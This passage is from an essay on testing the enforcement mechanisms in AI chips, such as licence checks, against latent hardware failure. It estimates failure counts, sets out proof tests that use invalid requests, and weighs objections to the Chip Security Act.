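It is uncertain how much of this applies to an enforcement function. Zheng and colleagues suspect that large, complex arithmetic units fail more often because they have more circuitry that can go wrong. A licence checker would be much smaller and do different work, and nobody has published a failure rate for one.

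### A million chips for five years

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that the enforcement function has a latent failure rate, λDU, of 10 FIT, and that a million chips run for five years, or 43,800 hours, without a test. The number with a dead enforcement function at the end is

1,000,000 × (1 − exp(−0.00000001 × 43,800)) ≈ 440

For a single chip this is an excellent result. Its PFDavg over the five years is about 0.0002, which is within SIL 3.

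The ByteDance data offer a rough check on the assumption of 10 FIT. Thirteen faulty GPUs in 35 million hours is about 370 FIT for a whole GPU, with a 95% range of about 200 to 640, though this is not a true constant rate because some of the GPUs may have been faulty from the start. Zheng and colleagues cite a Meta training run that gives a similar figure. Hardware failed every 2.78 hours across 16,000 GPUs, and silent corruption in GPUs caused about 1.4% of the failures, which works out at roughly 315 FIT. Assuming 10 FIT therefore attributes about 3% of a GPU's silent faults to the enforcement function. This seems fair for a small circuit, but the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

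The table shows how many of the million chips would have a dead enforcement function at the end of the fifth year, just before any test due then. The 40% coverage is borrowed from the stress tests that missed 60% of ByteDance's defective GPUs:

| Testing | 10 FIT | 100 FIT | 370 FIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 440 | 4,400 | 16,000 |
| Yearly, 40% coverage | 300 | 3,000 | 11,000 |
| Yearly, perfect | 90 | 880 | 3,200 |
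| Monthly, perfect | 7 | 70 | 270 |

All the figures assume a constant failure rate, an assumption that the ByteDance GPUs give reason to doubt. If the rate instead rose in proportion to a chip's age, and the first year still produced about 90 failures, the total would grow with the square of time. Five years without a test would then leave about 2,200 dead functions instead of 440.

How much 440 dead enforcement functions matter depends on the rule. If they are scattered at random, a training run on 10,000 chips includes about four of the affected chips. The other 9,996 still block a prohibited job, so a rule against very large runs remains almost fully effective. A rule about single chips, such as a limit on where each one may be located, is not enforced on any of the 440. If every eight chips shared one guarantee processor, about 55 of the 125,000 processors would be dead, which would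 still leave about 440 chips without enforcement.

A systematic failure would be much worse. A faulty firmware update could disable the check on all million chips in a few days, and failure rates don't account for that. One well-chosen test on one updated chip would reveal the fault.

### Requests that should be refused

If a fault in the licence check prevents a chip from renewing its licence, the licence expires, the chip stops, and the owner complains within hours. This fault needs no proof test, because the design has made the failure safe.

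In the other case, the licence check accepts everything. When the owner renews the licence on time, the chip accepts it, as a working chip would. Five years of successful renewals are therefore no evidence that the chip can refuse an invalid licence. Similarly, the stem of the failed valve at Browns Ferry moved correctly in every quarterly test.

The remedy is to send the chip a request that it should refuse. A tester could proceed like this:

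1. Send a valid request and confirm that the chip accepts it. Otherwise a chip that has lost its connection would seem to pass the next step.
2. Send an invalid request, for example a licence issued for a different chip, attached to a small and harmless job.
3. Confirm that the chip refuses, and that the job did not run.
4. Send a valid request again and confirm that the chip works, so that the test doesn't leave it locked.
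5. Record the result, and take the chip out of service if it accepted the invalid request.

The third step matters because one part decides whether to refuse and another stops the chip. A test that ends when the checker returns "refused" has the same gap as Buncefield's monthly test, which stopped at the alarm. Checking the result alone is still useful as a frequent partial test because it need not interrupt work.

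An invalid request sent to test the chip should take the same path through it as a real request. On the Deepwater Horizon, routine tests through one hydraulic circuit missed a miswired valve in the other circuit. A separate test mode for licences could similarly miss a fault in the path that real requests take.

One invalid request is enough to expose a check that accepts everything. But many silent faults depend on the data, as with the core that failed on one power of 1.1 and not on its neighbour. If a faulty check wrongly accepts a share q of invalid requests, the chance that it refuses all of n random ones is

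(1 − q)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of catching the fault, a tester needs about 3 / q requests, which is 30 if the check wrongly accepts one in ten and 300 if it wrongly accepts one in a hundred. The tests are therefore best at finding the most damaging faults. But the requests must vary, because sending the same expired licence every month would test only one pattern of data, and the check might fail on all the others.

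A chip could also test itself every day by sending itself invalid requests. This would be quick and easy to run, and would shorten the time that most faults stay hidden. But the chip would be reporting its own result, and like a defibrillator with its ready light on, it could report that it is working when it isn't. Somebody outside still has to send requests from time to time and check what the chip does.

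Designers can make some of these faults safe instead. If the checker signals permission with a single bit, a stuck bit may grant permission permanently. If the checker must instead produce a long code that the next circuit compares with the right value, most faults would produce a wrong code and stop the chip. This wouldn't help with a fault that occurs earlier, while the checker is deciding whether to grant permission.

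### Testing across borders and owners

An oil company wants its shutdown valve to work because its own people and property are at risk, but the owner of an AI chip may gain nothing from a working licence check. A government that worried about the owner's conduct would have little reason to accept the results of tests the owner ran, even though leaving the tests to owners would be cheap.

The chip's manufacturer knows the design best and could send test requests over the network. Nvidia already has software that monitors chips in many data centres. But a Chinese or European owner might not want an American company to send requests that can stop its machines, and a foreign government would have to trust the company's report of the results.

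Inspectors could instead visit and test chips. If 440 chips in a million had a failed function, inspectors would need to test about 6,800 chips chosen at random to have a 95% chance of finding even one. That is feasible if spread over many sites, but hard to repeat every month. Inspectors would also need a list of chips from which to draw a fair sample. The March version of the Chip Security Act lets the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, but doesn't require it to. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, partly because it would help to verify a later treaty.

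Combining remote tests with in-person inspections looks most practical. The guarantee processor in the flexHEG design can authenticate its data, so a tester in one country could send an invalid request to a chip in another and receive a signed refusal. Anyone with the right key could verify the signature. Two governments could jointly draw the serial numbers of the chips to test, and both could keep the results. The signature would show which processor had answered, but not that the chip beside it had stopped, so inspectors from both sides would still need to watch a smaller sample in person.

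Remote tests lasting two minutes a month would take 24 minutes a year, or about 0.005% of a chip's working time. But thousands of GPUs work on one job together, and all of them wait if one pauses. Meta avoids this by running its slow tests on machines that are already out for maintenance. Tests could also be done when large training jobs stop, which happened every few hours in the run on 16,000 GPUs. Some tests should still take place while the chip is hot and busy, because restarting can make faults disappear.

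### Objections and replies

Owners have good reason to worry about chips that stop wrongly. If the enforcement function stopped healthy chips at a rate of 10 FIT, a job on 10,000 chips would lose one every 10,000 hours, or about 14 months. Hardware failures in Meta's run came to about 22,500 FIT per GPU, so wrongful stops would add less than 0.1% to that rate. Even at 1,000 FIT, they would add less than 5%.

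An outage of the service that issues licences is a bigger danger, because every chip could stop at once. Longer licences reduce this danger. If a licence is valid for 30 days and chips renew weekly, no chip stops until an outage has lasted at least 23 days. But a chip can then work for up to 30 days after a government decides to cut it off. That delay seems acceptable for export rules, but it would be too long for an emergency stop.

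Security specialists object that a mandatory mechanism is itself a weak point. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. Officials had repeatedly said it was secure, but in 1994 an AT&T researcher revealed a serious design flaw. Only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

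CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* gives the reply of the bill's supporters, that the act forbids kill switches and back doors. The clause it quotes, from an earlier text of the bill, says only that nobody may read the act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch, so a manufacturer could still add one. The reply is fair for location checks, which need no power to stop a chip, but not for licences or a guarantee processor with a set of rules, which can work only if something can stop the chip. The Clipper precedent applies strongly to those mechanisms. It is a good argument for the outside audits that *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls for, and against adding a separate test interface that somebody would also have to secure.

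Chip makers have opposed even location checks. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". An NBC News story about a June letter supporting the bill also quotes the association's view that complex, costly and unproven features could undermine trust in American chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion, although vendors in a Shenzhen market openly sold controlled H100s.

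The claim that tracking is infeasible looks weak. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked for confirmation. *Chips Security Act gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026) reports that six companies signed the June letter. They specialise in tracking shipments of sensitive technology, so they stand to gain from the bill.

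The better objection is that the mechanism is untested. A mechanism that works in a demonstration may not work after years in a hot, busy data centre. A trial could answer part of this objection before any law depended on the mechanism. By the formula for tests without a failure, showing with 95% confidence that λDU is below 10 FIT takes 300 million device-hours, or about 34,000 chips running for a year. Every chip must refuse an invalid request at the end of that year. The trial should then continue, since 40% of the defects in ByteDance's GPUs were found only around the end of the first year.
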